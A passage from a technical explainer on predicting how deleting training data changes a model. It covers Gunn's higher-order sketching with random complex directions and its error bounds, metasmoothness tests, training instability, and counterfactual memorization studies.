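2. The distance from there to 9 is $8 + z$. The second step covers half of it, weakened by the factor $1 - z$, so it adds $(1 - z)(4 + 0.5z) = 4 - 3.5z - 0.5z^2$.
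3. The run ends at $5 - 4.5z - 0.5z^2$.

At $z = 1$ this is 0, the right answer for deleting both numbers. Without the $z^2$ term it would be 0.5, the sum of the MAGIC scores.

Real training also involves division, square roots and exponentials. The computer replaces each of these functions with its Taylor polynomial around the current value. For example, it replaces division by $3 - z$ with multiplication by $1/3 + z/9 + z^2/27 + \dots$, which gives the series for the three-number model. Gunn proves the results for calculations made only of additions and multiplications, but explains that they also hold for the other functions in a neural network if each has a polynomial approximation near its real inputs.

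The method is a form of forward-mode differentiation because it propagates derivatives in the same direction as the training run. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Automatic Differentiation* (2014) treats the first-order version as arithmetic with dual numbers, in which $z^2$ counts as zero. The same idea is used in physics, where *A first study of strong isospin breaking effects in lattice QCD* (2026) uses truncated polynomials to follow a small change in mass through the equations for quarks. Existing software may follow a different convention for the coefficients. For example, *Collapsing Taylor Mode Automatic Differentiation* (2025) writes the series with a separate factor $1/r!$, so its second coefficient is twice the coefficient of $z^2$ here.

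Unlike MAGIC's backward pass, a forward calculation can discard each state after using it, and its extra memory depends only on the degree $s$. No known backward method quickly computes the higher derivatives for every example. A forward calculation gives the derivatives of all orders up to $s$ along one direction, using on the order of $s \log s$ times the computation of ordinary training.

However, the polynomial run above used the direction that deletes both numbers, so it predicted only the effect of deleting both. It also took more computation than retraining without them.

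### Estimating a deletion from a random direction

Now let the downweights be $z\psi_1, \dots, z\psi_n$, where $\psi$ is a random vector of length 1 with complex entries. Such a run doesn't correspond to deleting anything. Let $q_r$ be the coefficient of $z^r$ in the measurement at the end. It equals

$$q_r = \sum_{i_1, \dots, i_r} T^{(r)}_{i_1 \dots i_r}\,\psi_{i_1} \cdots \psi_{i_r},$$

a random mixture of all $n^r$ coefficients of that order. To pick out the part that belongs to $D$, let

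$$c = \sum_{j \in D} \overline{\psi_j},$$

where the bar reverses the sign of the imaginary part. Then the average over random directions satisfies

$$\binom{n + r - 1}{r}\,\mathbb{E}\big[q_r\,c^r\big] = \sum_{i_1, \dots, i_r \in D} T^{(r)}_{i_1 \dots i_r},$$

and the right-hand side is exactly the order-$r$ term of the prediction. In statistical terms, the estimate is unbiased.

This works because multiplying complex numbers adds their angles, and the bar reverses an angle. Each training example gets its own random angle in $\psi$. At order two, the product $q_2 c^2$ contains terms such as $\psi_a \psi_b \overline{\psi_e}\,\overline{\psi_g}$. If the pairs $(a, b)$ and $(e, g)$ consist of the same examples, the angles cancel and the term is positive. Otherwise some angle is left over, and the term averages to zero because that angle is equally likely to point in any direction. Only coefficients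 for pairs inside $D$ therefore remain after averaging.

A single direction gives a noisy answer. If $D$ has $d$ members, the variance of one estimate is at most

$$(4d)^r\,\|T^{(r)}\|_F^2,$$

where the Frobenius norm $\|T^{(r)}\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. The formula doesn't contain $n$ or the number of parameters, so a larger model needs more directions only if its coefficients are larger in total.

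### Why the directions have to be complex

The function for two copies of a document, $f = 1 - w_1 w_2$, shows the estimate at work. Deleting both copies has a second-order effect of −1 and no effect at any other order. With $n = 2$ and $r = 2$, the factor in front of the average is 3, so each direction gives the estimate $-3\,\psi_1\psi_2\,c^2$. Here are the results for six directions:

| Direction | Coefficient of $z^2$ | $c^2$ | Estimate |
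|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | −0.5 | 2 | −3 |
| $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| $(1, i)/\sqrt{2}$ | $-0.5i$ | $-i$ | −1.5 |
| $(1, -i)/\sqrt{2}$ | $0.5i$ | $i$ | −1.5 |

The six estimates average −1, which is the correct value and also the exact average over all complex directions. The four estimates from real directions average −0.75, which is the exact average over all real directions, so drawing more real directions would make the estimate more precise without correcting its bias.

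Multiplying the real result by 4/3 would correct this case but make others worse. For the function $f = w_1^2$, deleting both training examples should give 1. Complex directions give 1 on average, but real ones give 1.5, which the correction would raise to 2. Squaring a real number removes its sign, while squaring a complex number still leaves an angle. With real directions, the product $\psi_1^2\psi_2^2$ is therefore never negative, so averaging can't separate a term in $w_1^2$ from a term in $w_2^2$. Gunn shows that this problem remains for any distribution of real directions, because separating the terms would require the product to average zero, which is possible only if at least one of the two entries is zero in every direction.

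Complex numbers also help in a related problem. *Hutchinson's Estimator is Bad at Kronecker-Trace-Estimation* (2023) studies how to estimate the trace of a large matrix (the sum of its diagonal) using only vectors built as products of $k$ smaller random ones. In the worst case, a relative error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $3^k/\varepsilon^2$ samples with real vectors and $2^k/\varepsilon^2$ with complex ones. For $k = 10$, $3^k$ is 59,049 and $2^k$ is 1,024. Real vectors still give the right average in that problem because the smaller vectors are drawn separately. The data deletion estimate uses the same vector $r$ times, which is why real directions fail there.

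Real directions are enough at order one. For higher orders, the complex version takes time almost proportional to $s$. The apparent alternative is to follow several real directions at once with a separate symbol for each, but the number of combinations to track then grows exponentially with $s$.

### The two algorithms

Precomputation receives the learning algorithm, a degree $s$ and a number of directions $k$:

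1. Draw $k$ random complex vectors $\psi$ of length 1, with one entry per training example.
2. For each vector, train the model on polynomials of degree $s$ with downweights $z\psi$.
3. Store the final parameters of each run. Every parameter is now a polynomial.

The vectors don't need to be stored if a pseudorandom function can regenerate any entry on demand. The $k$ runs don't depend on each other, so a developer can spread them over many machines.

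Prediction receives the deletion set $D$ and the measurement $\phi$:

1. Run $\phi$ on each stored polynomial model. If $\phi$ is the loss on a sentence, this means running the model on that sentence with polynomial parameters. The result is a polynomial with coefficients $q_0, \dots, q_s$.
2. For each direction, add up the entries of $\overline{\psi}$ that belong to $D$ to get $c$.
3. For each order $r$ from 0 to $s$, combine the $k$ values of $q_r c^r$ by a median of means and multiply by the factor $\binom{n+r-1}{r}$.
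4. Add up the orders.

Applying $\phi$ to each polynomial before estimating anything keeps sampling error out of $\phi$'s input. If we instead estimated the deleted model's parameters first and then applied $\phi$, every estimate would contain noise, which a non-linear $\phi$ would distort. For instance, if the measurement is the square of a parameter, errors of +1 and −1 in an estimate of 0 both give 1. In the two-step example, squaring the polynomial $5 - 4.5z - 0.5z^2$ gives $25 - 45z + 15.25z^2$ plus higher powers. These three coefficients are exactly those of the squared output, even though we dropped higher powers earlier, because a coefficient of order $r$ depends only on input coefficients up to order $r$.

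This is also why precomputation doesn't need $\phi$. Running $\phi$ afterwards on the stored models gives the same coefficients as including it in the training calculation. Gunn needs no assumption about the learning algorithm alone, only about the measurement taken after training. Some parameters may change wildly when the data changes, and the prediction can still be accurate if those changes cancel or don't affect the output.

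The algorithm uses a median of means so that a few extreme estimates don't distort the result. It divides the $k$ estimates into $m$ blocks of equal size, averages each block, and takes the median of the averages. If the estimates are complex, it does this separately for the real and imaginary parts. Suppose five blocks average −0.9, −1.1, −1.0, 3.8 and −0.8. Their mean is 0, because one block contained a very large estimate, but their median is −0.9. If one estimate has standard deviation $\sigma$, the median of means differs from the true value by more than $\sigma\sqrt{4m/k}$ with probability at most $2e^{-m/8}$. An equally strong guarantee can't be proved for ordinary averaging here, because the bound on the variance doesn't rule out rare, huge estimates.

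### The error bound

The theorem relies on an assumption called stability, which limits the size of the Taylor coefficients. A response function is $\alpha$-stable if

$$\|T^{(r)}\|_F \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r}$$

for every $B > 0$ and every order $r \ge 1$. The function $\alpha$ may take the value infinity. The faster the coefficients shrink from one order to the next, the more slowly $\alpha$ can grow with $B$.

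For any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there are values of $s$, $k$ and $m$ for which the prediction $\nu$ satisfies

$$|\nu - f(\mathbf{1}_D)| \le \varepsilon \cdot \alpha(4\sqrt{d})$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$, for any deletion set of up to $d$ examples. This is Theorem 2 of *How to sketch a learning algorithm*. Up to logarithmic factors in $1/\varepsilon$, precomputation takes $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ times as much computation as training, prediction takes that many times as much as running the model (plus the time to read the entries for $D$), and storage grows by the same factor. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about four times as many directions.

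The proof adds two errors. The first comes from stopping at degree $s$. The vector $\mathbf{1}_D$ has Euclidean norm $\sqrt{d}$, so the order-$r$ term is at most $\|T^{(r)}\|_F\,(\sqrt{d})^r$. With $B = 4\sqrt{d}$, stability bounds this by $\alpha(4\sqrt{d})/4^r$. The omitted terms therefore sum to at most $\alpha(4\sqrt{d})/4^s$.

The second error comes from sampling. By the variance bound, the standard deviation of one order-$r$ estimate is at most $(2\sqrt{d})^r\,\|T^{(r)}\|_F$, and stability makes this at most $\alpha(4\sqrt{d})/2^r$. The median of means multiplies it by $\sqrt{4m/k}$. Since $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \dots$ never exceeds 1, the sampling errors of all the orders together are at most $\sqrt{4m/k}\;\alpha(4\sqrt{d})$. The total is

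$$\left(\frac{1}{4^s} + \sqrt{\frac{4m}{k}}\right)\alpha(4\sqrt{d}),$$

except with probability $2s\,e^{-m/8}$. The factor 4 in $4\sqrt{d}$ is there to make both sums shrink.

Whether such a bound is useful depends on the size of $\alpha$. Under the same assumption, the true effect of deleting $D$ is at most $\alpha(4\sqrt{d})/3$, which follows from setting $s = 0$ and summing $1/4 + 1/16 + \dots$. Predicting "no change" therefore has an error of at most $\alpha(4\sqrt{d})/3$, and the theorem improves on this bound only if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/3.

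For a model that outputs the mean of $n$ numbers with standard deviation $\sigma$, $\alpha$ is exactly $\sigma B/\sqrt{n}$ when $B \le \sqrt{n}$ and infinite for larger $B$. The theorem therefore covers deletions of up to a sixteenth of the data, with a guaranteed error of $4\varepsilon\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$. It gives no guarantee for the three-number model, although the Taylor series converges for that model.

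If 100 numbers are deleted from a set of 1,600 with a standard deviation of 1, the prediction's error at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is guaranteed to be at most 0.1. If the deleted numbers are on average 2 above the mean, deleting them lowers the output by 0.133, and the guarantee is just enough to establish the direction of the change. If they are chosen at random, the output typically changes by only about 0.006, and it would have been better to predict no change.

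The probability $\delta$ applies to one deletion set and one measurement, chosen without looking at the random directions. For at least a 99% chance that 1,000 such predictions are all within the bound, it is enough to use $\delta = 0.00001$ for each, which roughly doubles the number of directions. The theorem doesn't cover a search that uses the predictions to pick the set with the largest apparent effect, because such a search is also more likely to pick sets whose sampling error happens to be large.

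### How many training runs the guarantee takes

The proof sets each of the two errors to half of $\varepsilon$, which gives

$$s = \log_4(2/\varepsilon), \qquad m = 8\ln(2s/\delta), \qquad k = 16m/\varepsilon^2.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, rounding up gives $s = 3$, $m = 52$ and $k = 83{,}200$, so precomputation would train the model 83,200 times on polynomials of degree 3. Gunn states the theorem without working out these constants; they are calculated here from the proof.

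The proof isn't designed to minimize $k$. Rounding $s$ up to 3 leaves almost all of the allowed error for sampling, and using it brings $k$ down to about 18,000. With the original formulas, even $\varepsilon = 0.3$, which is barely better than predicting no change, needs about 8,500 directions.

Each polynomial run also takes longer than an ordinary one. With degree 3, one multiplication becomes 25 real multiplications, counting those needed for complex numbers. By this measure, 83,200 polynomial runs take as much computation as about 2.1 million ordinary training runs. Storing the results for a model with a billion parameters also takes about 2,000 TB, because each of the 83,200 directions needs 24 GB for its three complex coefficients, at four bytes per real number.

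In the microgpt demonstration, Gunn used 500 directions with degrees up to 3 and a single block, which makes the estimate an ordinary average. The theorem gives no guarantee with these settings, since its bound on the failure probability exceeds 1 when $m = 1$, so the demonstration has to be judged by its measured results. Each multiplication in ordinary training became 25 for each direction, so the 500 directions together took about as many multiplications as 12,500 training runs. The same settings would need 12 TB of storage for the billion-parameter model.

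Retraining takes one run per deletion set, and the developer can then take any number of measurements on the retrained model. The sketch with 500 directions would therefore use less computation than retraining only after about 12,500 different deletion sets, and the one with the full guarantee only after about 2.1 million. Few people need predictions for that many deletion sets from one model. MAGIC takes 3 to 5 training runs per measurement, so the sketch with 500 directions would use less computation than MAGIC after about 2,500 to 4,200 measurements, though MAGIC's predictions are only first-order.

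Once the sketch exists, whether predicting is faster than retraining depends on how long the original training took. Suppose that training on an example takes three times as much computation as running the model on it. A prediction requires running the measurement on 83,200 polynomial models, which is equivalent to about 2.1 million ordinary evaluations. Training a classifier for 12 passes over the 50,000 photos of CIFAR-10 is equivalent to 1.8 million, so retraining it would be slightly quicker than making one prediction. For the language model that Bordt and Pawelczyk trained on 210 billion tokens, predicting the loss on a 100-token passage would take about 3,000 times less computation than retraining. The advantage grows with the length of training because the number of directions stays the same.

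### Which deletions stand out from the noise

The accuracy of an estimate from 500 directions depends on how much of the measurement's total sensitivity to the data comes from the deleted examples. For example, someone might want to delete 18 examples from a dataset of 50,000 and predict the effect using only the first-order term. If the measurement depends only on those 18, and equally on each, the standard error is about 4.5% of the true effect. If it depends equally on all 50,000, the standard error is 1.7 times the true effect, and the prediction is mostly noise. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the effect would take about 139,000 directions, and computing the derivative for each of the 50,000 examples separately would then take fewer runs.

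In the artist's case, the scheme could thus confirm that an image depended heavily on the artist's pictures. A small predicted effect would mean only that the true effect is small compared with the image's dependence on the training data as a whole, which would usually be true for an artist who contributed one picture in a million.

Chen and colleagues use backward passes to choose directions that focus on the changes that matter for a known list of measurements. But the number of passes is limited, so choosing more directions for some measurements leaves fewer for others. Across 1,000 CIFAR-10 test photos, total sensitivity to the training data varied by 8.6 orders of magnitude, and the most sensitive quarter accounted for 99.2% of the sum of squares. With 500 backward passes, their method MAGE had an LDS of 0.92 on that quarter but only 0.35 on the least sensitive one. With random directions,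 the sampling error for each measurement scales with its sensitivity, so using the same stored models for strong and weak measurements doesn't make the predictions for weak ones less accurate.

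## Checking whether training is stable enough to predict

Predicting from derivatives means assuming that the response function's behavior near the full training set indicates its value after the deletion. Ilyas and Engstrom illustrate this with a small change to one example's weight. If the change moves the measurement by 0.01, doubling the change should move it by about 0.02. If doubling the change moves the measurement by −0.3 instead, no simple predictor is likely to work, and many standard training routines are irregular in this way. Gunn's error bound requires stability, a condition on derivatives of every order. Developers can partly test for both kinds of regularity before relying on a prediction.

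### Metasmoothness and its three-run test

Engstrom and colleagues call their measure metasmoothness. The test needs three training runs with the same random choices, a direction $v$ in which to change the training setup, and a small step $h$. For downweights, the runs use $0$, $hv$ and $2hv$. The slope between the first two runs should be close to the slope between the last two, and metasmoothness measures how much they differ:

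$$S = \left|\frac{f(2hv) - 2f(hv) + f(\mathbf{0})}{h^2}\right|.$$

Lower values of $S$ mean a smoother response. For the model trained on 1, 2 and 9, with $h = 0.1$ on the 9, the three outputs are 4, 3.828 and 3.643. The slopes between them are −1.72 and −1.85, so $S$ is about 1.23. The test doesn't use metagradients, so numerical errors in computing them can't affect it.

It is hard to say whether 1.23 is good, and the developer may not have chosen a measurement yet. Engstrom and colleagues therefore mostly use a second version, which is computed from the trained parameters. A parameter counts as +1 if it moved in the same direction in both steps and −1 if it reversed. The score is the average over all parameters, weighted by how far each one moved from the first run to the third. Suppose three parameters moved by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 overall, and only the last one reversed. The score is 0.6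 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the maximum is 1.

This score can miss some irregular behavior. A parameter that moves by 0.01 in the first step and by 5 in the second counts as full agreement, because only the signs matter. A parameter that jumps by 5 and then returns almost to its starting value gets almost no weight. Still, on CIFAR-10, the score strongly predicted how far Engstrom and colleagues could raise a model's validation loss by following metagradients.

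In that study, the direction $v$ was random noise added to the pixels of 1,000 training images. A developer who wants to predict deletions should change the data weights instead. Testing in the direction of one deletion set takes two extra training runs, while retraining without that set takes only one, so the test saves computation only if its result also holds for many other deletion sets.

### Making a training recipe smoother

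Engstrom and colleagues often got infinite metagradients from standard training recipes, and Adam is one source of them. Adam divides each update by the square root of $v$, its running average of the squared gradient, and the slope of a square root is infinite at zero. If $v$ is $10^{-12}$, the slope is 500,000. Ilyas and Engstrom added $10^{-6}$ inside the root for Gemma-2B, which reduces that slope to 500, and $10^{-8}$ for GPT-2.

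Engstrom and colleagues looked for other helpful changes by trying a fixed list of modifications to ResNet-9 and measuring the score for each combination. These made training smoother:

- widening the network;
- placing batch normalization, which rescales internal values using their average and spread over the batch, before the network's nonlinear functions instead of after them;
- scaling down the output of the last layer.

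They also replaced max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, with average pooling. A tiny change in the data can alter which value is largest, which suddenly sends the gradient through a different part of the network. Ilyas and Engstrom used log-sum-exp pooling, a smooth version of the maximum, and multiplied the last layer's output by 0.04.

The smoothest recipes were nearly as accurate as the best ones. But modifying the recipe changes the learning algorithm, so the predictions describe models trained with the modified recipe. A model trained with the standard recipe may respond differently to the same deletion.

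An experiment on data poisoning, in which an attacker alters training data to harm a model, gives some idea of how well effects found with the smooth recipe carry over to a standard one. Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to alter 1,000 of 40,000 training images, which lowered the smooth recipe's accuracy from about 92% to 78%. The same images lowered a standard recipe's accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%, so most of the drop carried over. However, the experiment altered images instead of deleting them, and it measured overall accuracy instead of the loss on one example.

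### Stability is stronger than continuity

Gunn starts from a bound on how far the measurement can move, called a modulus of continuity. A response function has modulus of continuity $\alpha$ at the full training set if

$$|f(w) - f(\mathbf{0})| \le \alpha(\|w\|)$$

for all downweights $w$, including complex ones. A standard result in complex analysis, Cauchy's estimate, turns this into a bound on the Taylor coefficients:

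$$\|T^{(r)}\|_{\text{op}} \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r}.$$

The operator norm on the left is the largest value the order-$r$ term can take in any direction of length 1. Stability requires the same inequality for the Frobenius norm, which is at least as large as the operator norm. So stability implies continuity, with a somewhat larger $\alpha$, but continuity doesn't imply stability with a useful $\alpha$.

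The functions $\sum_i w_i^2$ and $(\sum_i w_i/100)^2$, each of 10,000 downweights, show the difference. Neither can exceed $\|w\|^2$ in size, so they have the same modulus of continuity, and both have operator norm 1 at order two. But the Frobenius norm is 100 for the first and 1 for the second, so Gunn's error bound is 100 times larger for the first. This is because the first function's sensitivity is spread over 10,000 independent directions, and random directions sample each of them poorly. Gunn therefore describes stability as continuity combined with a limit on the stable rank, which is the number of directions that matter.

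The complex downweights matter even though nobody deletes an imaginary amount of data. Suppose a model's only parameter is

$$f(w) = \frac{1}{1 + 25w^2}.$$

This function falls smoothly from 1 to 0.038 as $w$ goes from 0 to 1, and with $h = 0.1$ it gets a perfect score of 1 in the three-run test on parameters. But at $w = 1$ its Taylor series predicts −24 at order two and 601 at order four. The function is infinite at $w = 0.2i$, so the series doesn't converge for any real or complex $w$ with magnitude above 0.2. Higher-order prediction can therefore fail even when the curve between keeping and deleting an example is smooth.

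| | Metasmoothness, parameter version | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | the trained parameters | one measurement |
| Examines | changes over two small steps | derivatives of every order at the full training set |
| Directions | one | all |
| Result | a score from −1 to 1 | a limit on the size of each order |

Metasmoothness also has one advantage, which is that its test takes actual steps and so can detect a sudden jump within them, whereas derivatives at the full training set can't detect a jump however close it is.

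### The microgpt experiments

Gunn tested stability on microgpt, the miniature language model from the earlier example, which trains with Adam on one name at a time. The standard recipe needed two changes. One was to replace ReLU, which is flat for negative inputs and rises in a straight line for positive ones, with GELU, which has a similar shape but no corner. A polynomial can't represent a corner. For example, ReLU of $0.1 - 0.2w$ is 0 at $w = 1$, but its Taylor series at $w = 0$ gives −0.1 at every order from the first up.

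The other change was to Adam's epsilon, the small constant that prevents division by zero. Gunn raised it from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-3}$ and moved it inside the square root. Adam normally takes steps of similar size whether a parameter's gradients are large or small, but with this epsilon it takes much smaller steps when the gradients are well below 0.03.

To estimate the Frobenius norms, Gunn ran training on polynomials in several random complex directions and computed coefficients up to order 100. For each direction, Gunn measured the loss on a different, randomly chosen training name. The estimates fell faster than exponentially, roughly as $2^{-cr^{3/2}}$ for some constant $c$. If the true norms do the same, $\alpha$ is finite for any number of deletions.

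A finite $\alpha$ can still be too large to be useful. If the norms were exactly $2^{-r^{3/2}}$, the error bound would multiply $\varepsilon$ by 2.3 for one deletion, about 1,080 for 18, and about 5.2 million for 100.

The estimates are also less reliable at high orders. The mean of the squared estimates equals the squared norm, but the variance can grow as $4^r$. For example, suppose there are 1,000 training examples and the function is $1/(1 - w_1)$, so only the first example matters. All the coefficient norms are exactly 1, and the function is infinite when the first example is deleted. Yet a typical random direction gives an estimate of 0.83 at order 1, 0.24 at order 3, 0.00009 at order 10, and about $10^{-86}$ at order 100. The mean is correct only because of extremely rare directions that point almost exactly at the first example, and a handful of samples will almost certainly miss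 them.

Some of the decline Gunn measured could therefore come from the estimation method. The $r^{3/2}$ pattern would eventually fall faster than the estimates in this example. This suggests that the true norms fall too, but 100 orders may not be enough to separate the two effects.

In the next experiment, Gunn avoided this difficulty by computing exact derivatives of the loss on "max" in the direction that deletes the 18 names with an "x". Gunn then retrained at downweights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and compared the results with Taylor approximations. The first-order approximation was not accurate enough, but higher orders followed the true curve well.

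The last experiment tests the complete scheme, with 500 random directions and approximations of order one, two and three. The higher orders again predicted better than the first, even though their sampling noise was larger. The variance bound allows the noise to grow with each order unless the norms fall by a factor of about 8.5 each time, and with 18 deletions it did grow. The sketched third-order prediction was closer to the truth than the exact third-order approximation, which Gunn attributes to chance. Sampling error must therefore have visibly changed the prediction, and another draw of 500 directions could have moved it the other way.

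These results show that the method can work on a model trained from scratch, and that the first-order approximation isn't always enough. The prediction tests cover only one small model, one deletion set and one measurement. Gunn calls the experiments "extremely minimal" and did not measure how the norms change with the number of training examples or parameters. In a May 2026 talk, Gunn said that stability "appears to be fully compatible with learning powerful AI models", but microgpt is weak evidence for that. No independent replication or published reply seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Chen and colleagues have used Gunn's idea of forward passes, but only at first order, so their results don't test whether the higher-order coefficients shrink.

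### Small changes that grow during training

Other research gives reason to doubt that large networks respond this regularly when they train from scratch. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network to a chosen step, copied it, and slightly changed the copy's parameters. They then trained both networks on identical batches with all other randomness fixed, so any later difference came from that change.

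They compared the two trained networks by measuring the loss along the straight line between their final parameters. If the loss rises along this line, a barrier separates the networks, and training has taken them to different low-loss regions. For ResNet-20, a small image classifier, changing a single parameter at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier on CIFAR-10. The same change made after 0.5% of training had much less effect. Halfway through training, a change had to be about 10% as large as the initial parameters to produce a barrier.

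Earlier work in 2020 by Frankle and colleagues and by Fort and colleagues had found a similar early period using a different test. They trained two copies of a network on different batches from some point onwards. The copies ended up in the same region if they separated after the first few passes over the data.

Kwok and colleagues changed parameters rather than data weights. One of their changes is still closely related to deleting an example, because it imitates an extra training step and deletion removes part of a step. They also found that the distance between the two networks grew along nearly the same curve whether the initial change was large or small. If training responded smoothly, doubling a small change should double the distance. Downweighting an example from the first few steps could therefore affect the final parameters in a way that no low-order polynomial describes.

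This fits the results for MAGIC, which failed over a full run of pretraining but worked well when it started from a fixed model taken after the first few hundred steps. Wider and shallower networks, larger batches and a slower initial rise in the learning rate reduced the sensitivity, while Adam and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) increased it. Even a wide, shallow network with a learning rate that rose ten times more slowly still had barriers after a change at the start of training.

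Fine-tuning was generally much more stable, but longer pretraining didn't always help. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT that had trained for 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. On two of the five language tasks, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. Fine-tuning the language model OLMo on mathematics problems also became less stable with longer pretraining. So a developer can't assume that a heavily pretrained model will respond smoothly to its fine-tuning data.

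### Parameters or measurements

Gunn's theorem requires only the measurement to be stable, so a large change in parameters may not matter. For example, two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons have different parameters but identical outputs. Kwok and colleagues tried to match their pairs of networks by reordering neurons, but this did not reduce the barriers. They also found that networks with larger barriers processed the same images more differently in their last hidden layers. The networks had therefore probably learned different functions, though a better matching method might find a similarity that this one missed.

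The networks still reached similar overall accuracy, so whether the divergence affects a prediction depends on the measurement. The average loss on 10,000 test images may barely change when a network moves to a different region, because improvements on some images offset declines on others. A change in the loss on a single image isn't offset in this way. In the retraining experiments on CIFAR-10 discussed earlier, changing the seed altered the output for a typical test image more than changing which half of the data the model trained on. Changing a seed is a larger intervention than changing one parameter, but the result shows that separate runs can agree on accuracy and disagree on individual images. Networks with no barrier between them can also differ on single examples.

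A function can also be formally stable and still be highly sensitive. For real $w$, $\sin(1000w)$ stays between −1 and 1, and its Taylor coefficients eventually shrink faster than exponentially, so it meets Gunn's definition. But the coefficients first grow to about $10^{432}$, and an accurate prediction at $w = 1$ would need well over a thousand orders. In practice, what matters is how small the terms are at the orders one can feasibly compute.

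The most direct check is to retrain at several downweights on a few deletion sets similar to those of interest, as Gunn did for the names with an "x". Using downweights of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 takes four runs per set and shows both the true effect of the deletion and the shape of the curve. If the prediction follows the curve at 0.25 but departs from it at 1, the deletion is too large for the number of orders used. If the prediction already fails at 0.25, the training recipe is probably not smooth enough. For the higher-order scheme, the developer can also compare the estimated terms without more training runs. The prediction is suspect if the terms grow from one order to the next, but shrinking terms don't rule out a jump further along the curve.

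### What a downweight cannot express smoothly

Some parts of a training pipeline change abruptly no matter how carefully the developer smooths the optimizer. A tokenizer, which splits text into the units a language model reads, is often built by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring units. Suppose one pair occurs 1,000 times in the training data, including 30 times in the deletion set, and another occurs 980 times, never in the deletion set. With downweight $w$ on the deletion set, the first pair's count is $1000 - 30w$. Once $w$ passes two thirds, this count falls below 980 and the tokenizer merges the other pair first. Every derivative of this choice is zero at $w = 0$, so a Taylor series around that point, of any order, wrongly predicts that the first pair is still merged first after deletion.

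Data filters with a cutoff cause the same problem, as in the earlier case where deleting one record let a similar one into the training set. So does early stopping, in which developers end training once the loss on held-out data stops improving. The stopping point is a whole number of steps, so it stays the same over a range of downweights and then jumps. Keeping the tokenizer, the filtered dataset and the number of steps fixed makes the response function smoother. The prediction then describes what would have happened if the developer had deleted the data but kept every decision based on it.

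In some models, multiplying an example's loss by zero doesn't remove the example from training. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and its loss compares each image with every caption in the batch, so a pair with zero weight on its own loss would still supply a wrong caption for all the other images. Engstrom and colleagues therefore rewrote the loss so that the weight also controls the pair's role in those comparisons. Batch normalization causes a similar problem, because an image with zero loss weight still contributes to the averages used to rescale the other images in its batch.

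Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs adds a random choice at every word. Suppose the randomness is fixed, and the computer draws 0.62 and picks a certain word if its probability is above that number. If a deletion lowers the probability from 0.63 to 0.61, the model writes a different word, and the rest of the text and all later training can change too. Differentiating through the recorded text leaves out this switch, so it applies only to the replay version of the question that Rege distinguishes. Averaging over many random draws makes the response smooth again, since a word's probability changes gradually, but it predicts the average run rather than one particular model.

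## Using leave-out predictions to explain outputs and study learning

How accurate a leave-out prediction has to be depends on its use.

| Use | Deletion set | Measurement | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying memorization | one example at a time | accuracy on that example | error well below the effect, averaged over runs |
| Tracing unwanted behavior | the top-ranked part of a fine-tuning set | how often the model misbehaves | a good ranking, if retraining follows |
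| Excluding a topic | every document on the topic | score on questions about it | the score itself, to tell whether it falls to chance |
| Copyright disputes | a work and its copies | log-probability of the disputed output | the right ratio between two probabilities |
| Sharing credit | many combinations of contributors | quality or probability of an output | small total error over all the combinations |

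### Memorization as a leave-out effect

A classifier may label a training photo correctly because it has learned what such photos look like, or because it has stored the label of that one photo. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, separate the two by leaving the photo out. The memorization of example $i$ is

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\mathcal{A}(T) \text{ labels } i \text{ correctly}] - \Pr[\mathcal{A}(T \setminus \{i\}) \text{ labels } i \text{ correctly}],$$

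with the probabilities taken over the randomness of training. If 95% of runs with a blurred photo of a bee get its label right, but only 20% of runs without it do, its memorization is 0.75.

Measuring this directly for 50,000 photos, with a standard deviation of 0.1, would take about five million training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data. For each example, they compared the models that had seen it with those that had not, so every model helped to estimate every example's score. With $t$ models and a fraction $p = 0.3$ left out, they prove that the mean squared error is at most

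$$\frac{1}{pt} + \frac{1}{(1-p)t} + \frac{e^{-pt/16}}{2}.$$

This gives a typical error of at most 0.035 for the 4,000 models trained on CIFAR-100, a photo collection with 100 classes, and 0.049 for 2,000 models trained on ImageNet. These are errors in a slightly different quantity, the average effect of adding the example to a random 70% of the data.

About 32% of the ImageNet training photos had a memorization score of 0.3 or more. Removing all of them and retraining lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random photos. So the memorized photos were, if anything, more useful than randomly chosen ones, although many were outliers or mislabeled.

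Feldman and Zhang also found 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100 in which one memorized training photo made the model at least 15 percentage points more likely to label one test photo correctly. When they removed the training photos in these pairs and retrained 100 times, accuracy on the 888 test photos involved fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. That accounted for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy, from 76.1% to 73.5%. The result supports Feldman's earlier theory that models need to memorize because much real data consists of rare cases with only one or two examples each. But some of the effect comes from how people assembled the datasets. Pairs with an effect above 40 percentage points were almost always near-duplicates or photos from the same series.

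They also tried keeping the network trained on all the data and retraining only its last layer on each subset, which was 720 times faster. They found only 38 examples with a score above 0.25 this way, compared with 18,099 using full retraining. In this network, a formula that applies a deletion only to the last layer, as Izzo and colleagues suggest for neural networks, would have missed nearly all of the memorization.

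### Memorization in language models

In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the definition to text, measuring performance by the share of tokens predicted correctly. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 small language models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Text in capital letters, tables and passages that mixed languages scored highest. A press release in capitals scored 0.65, while a notice to investors that differed from many others only in the company and the figures scored 0.04. Very hard documents also scored low, because even the models trained on them predicted them badly.

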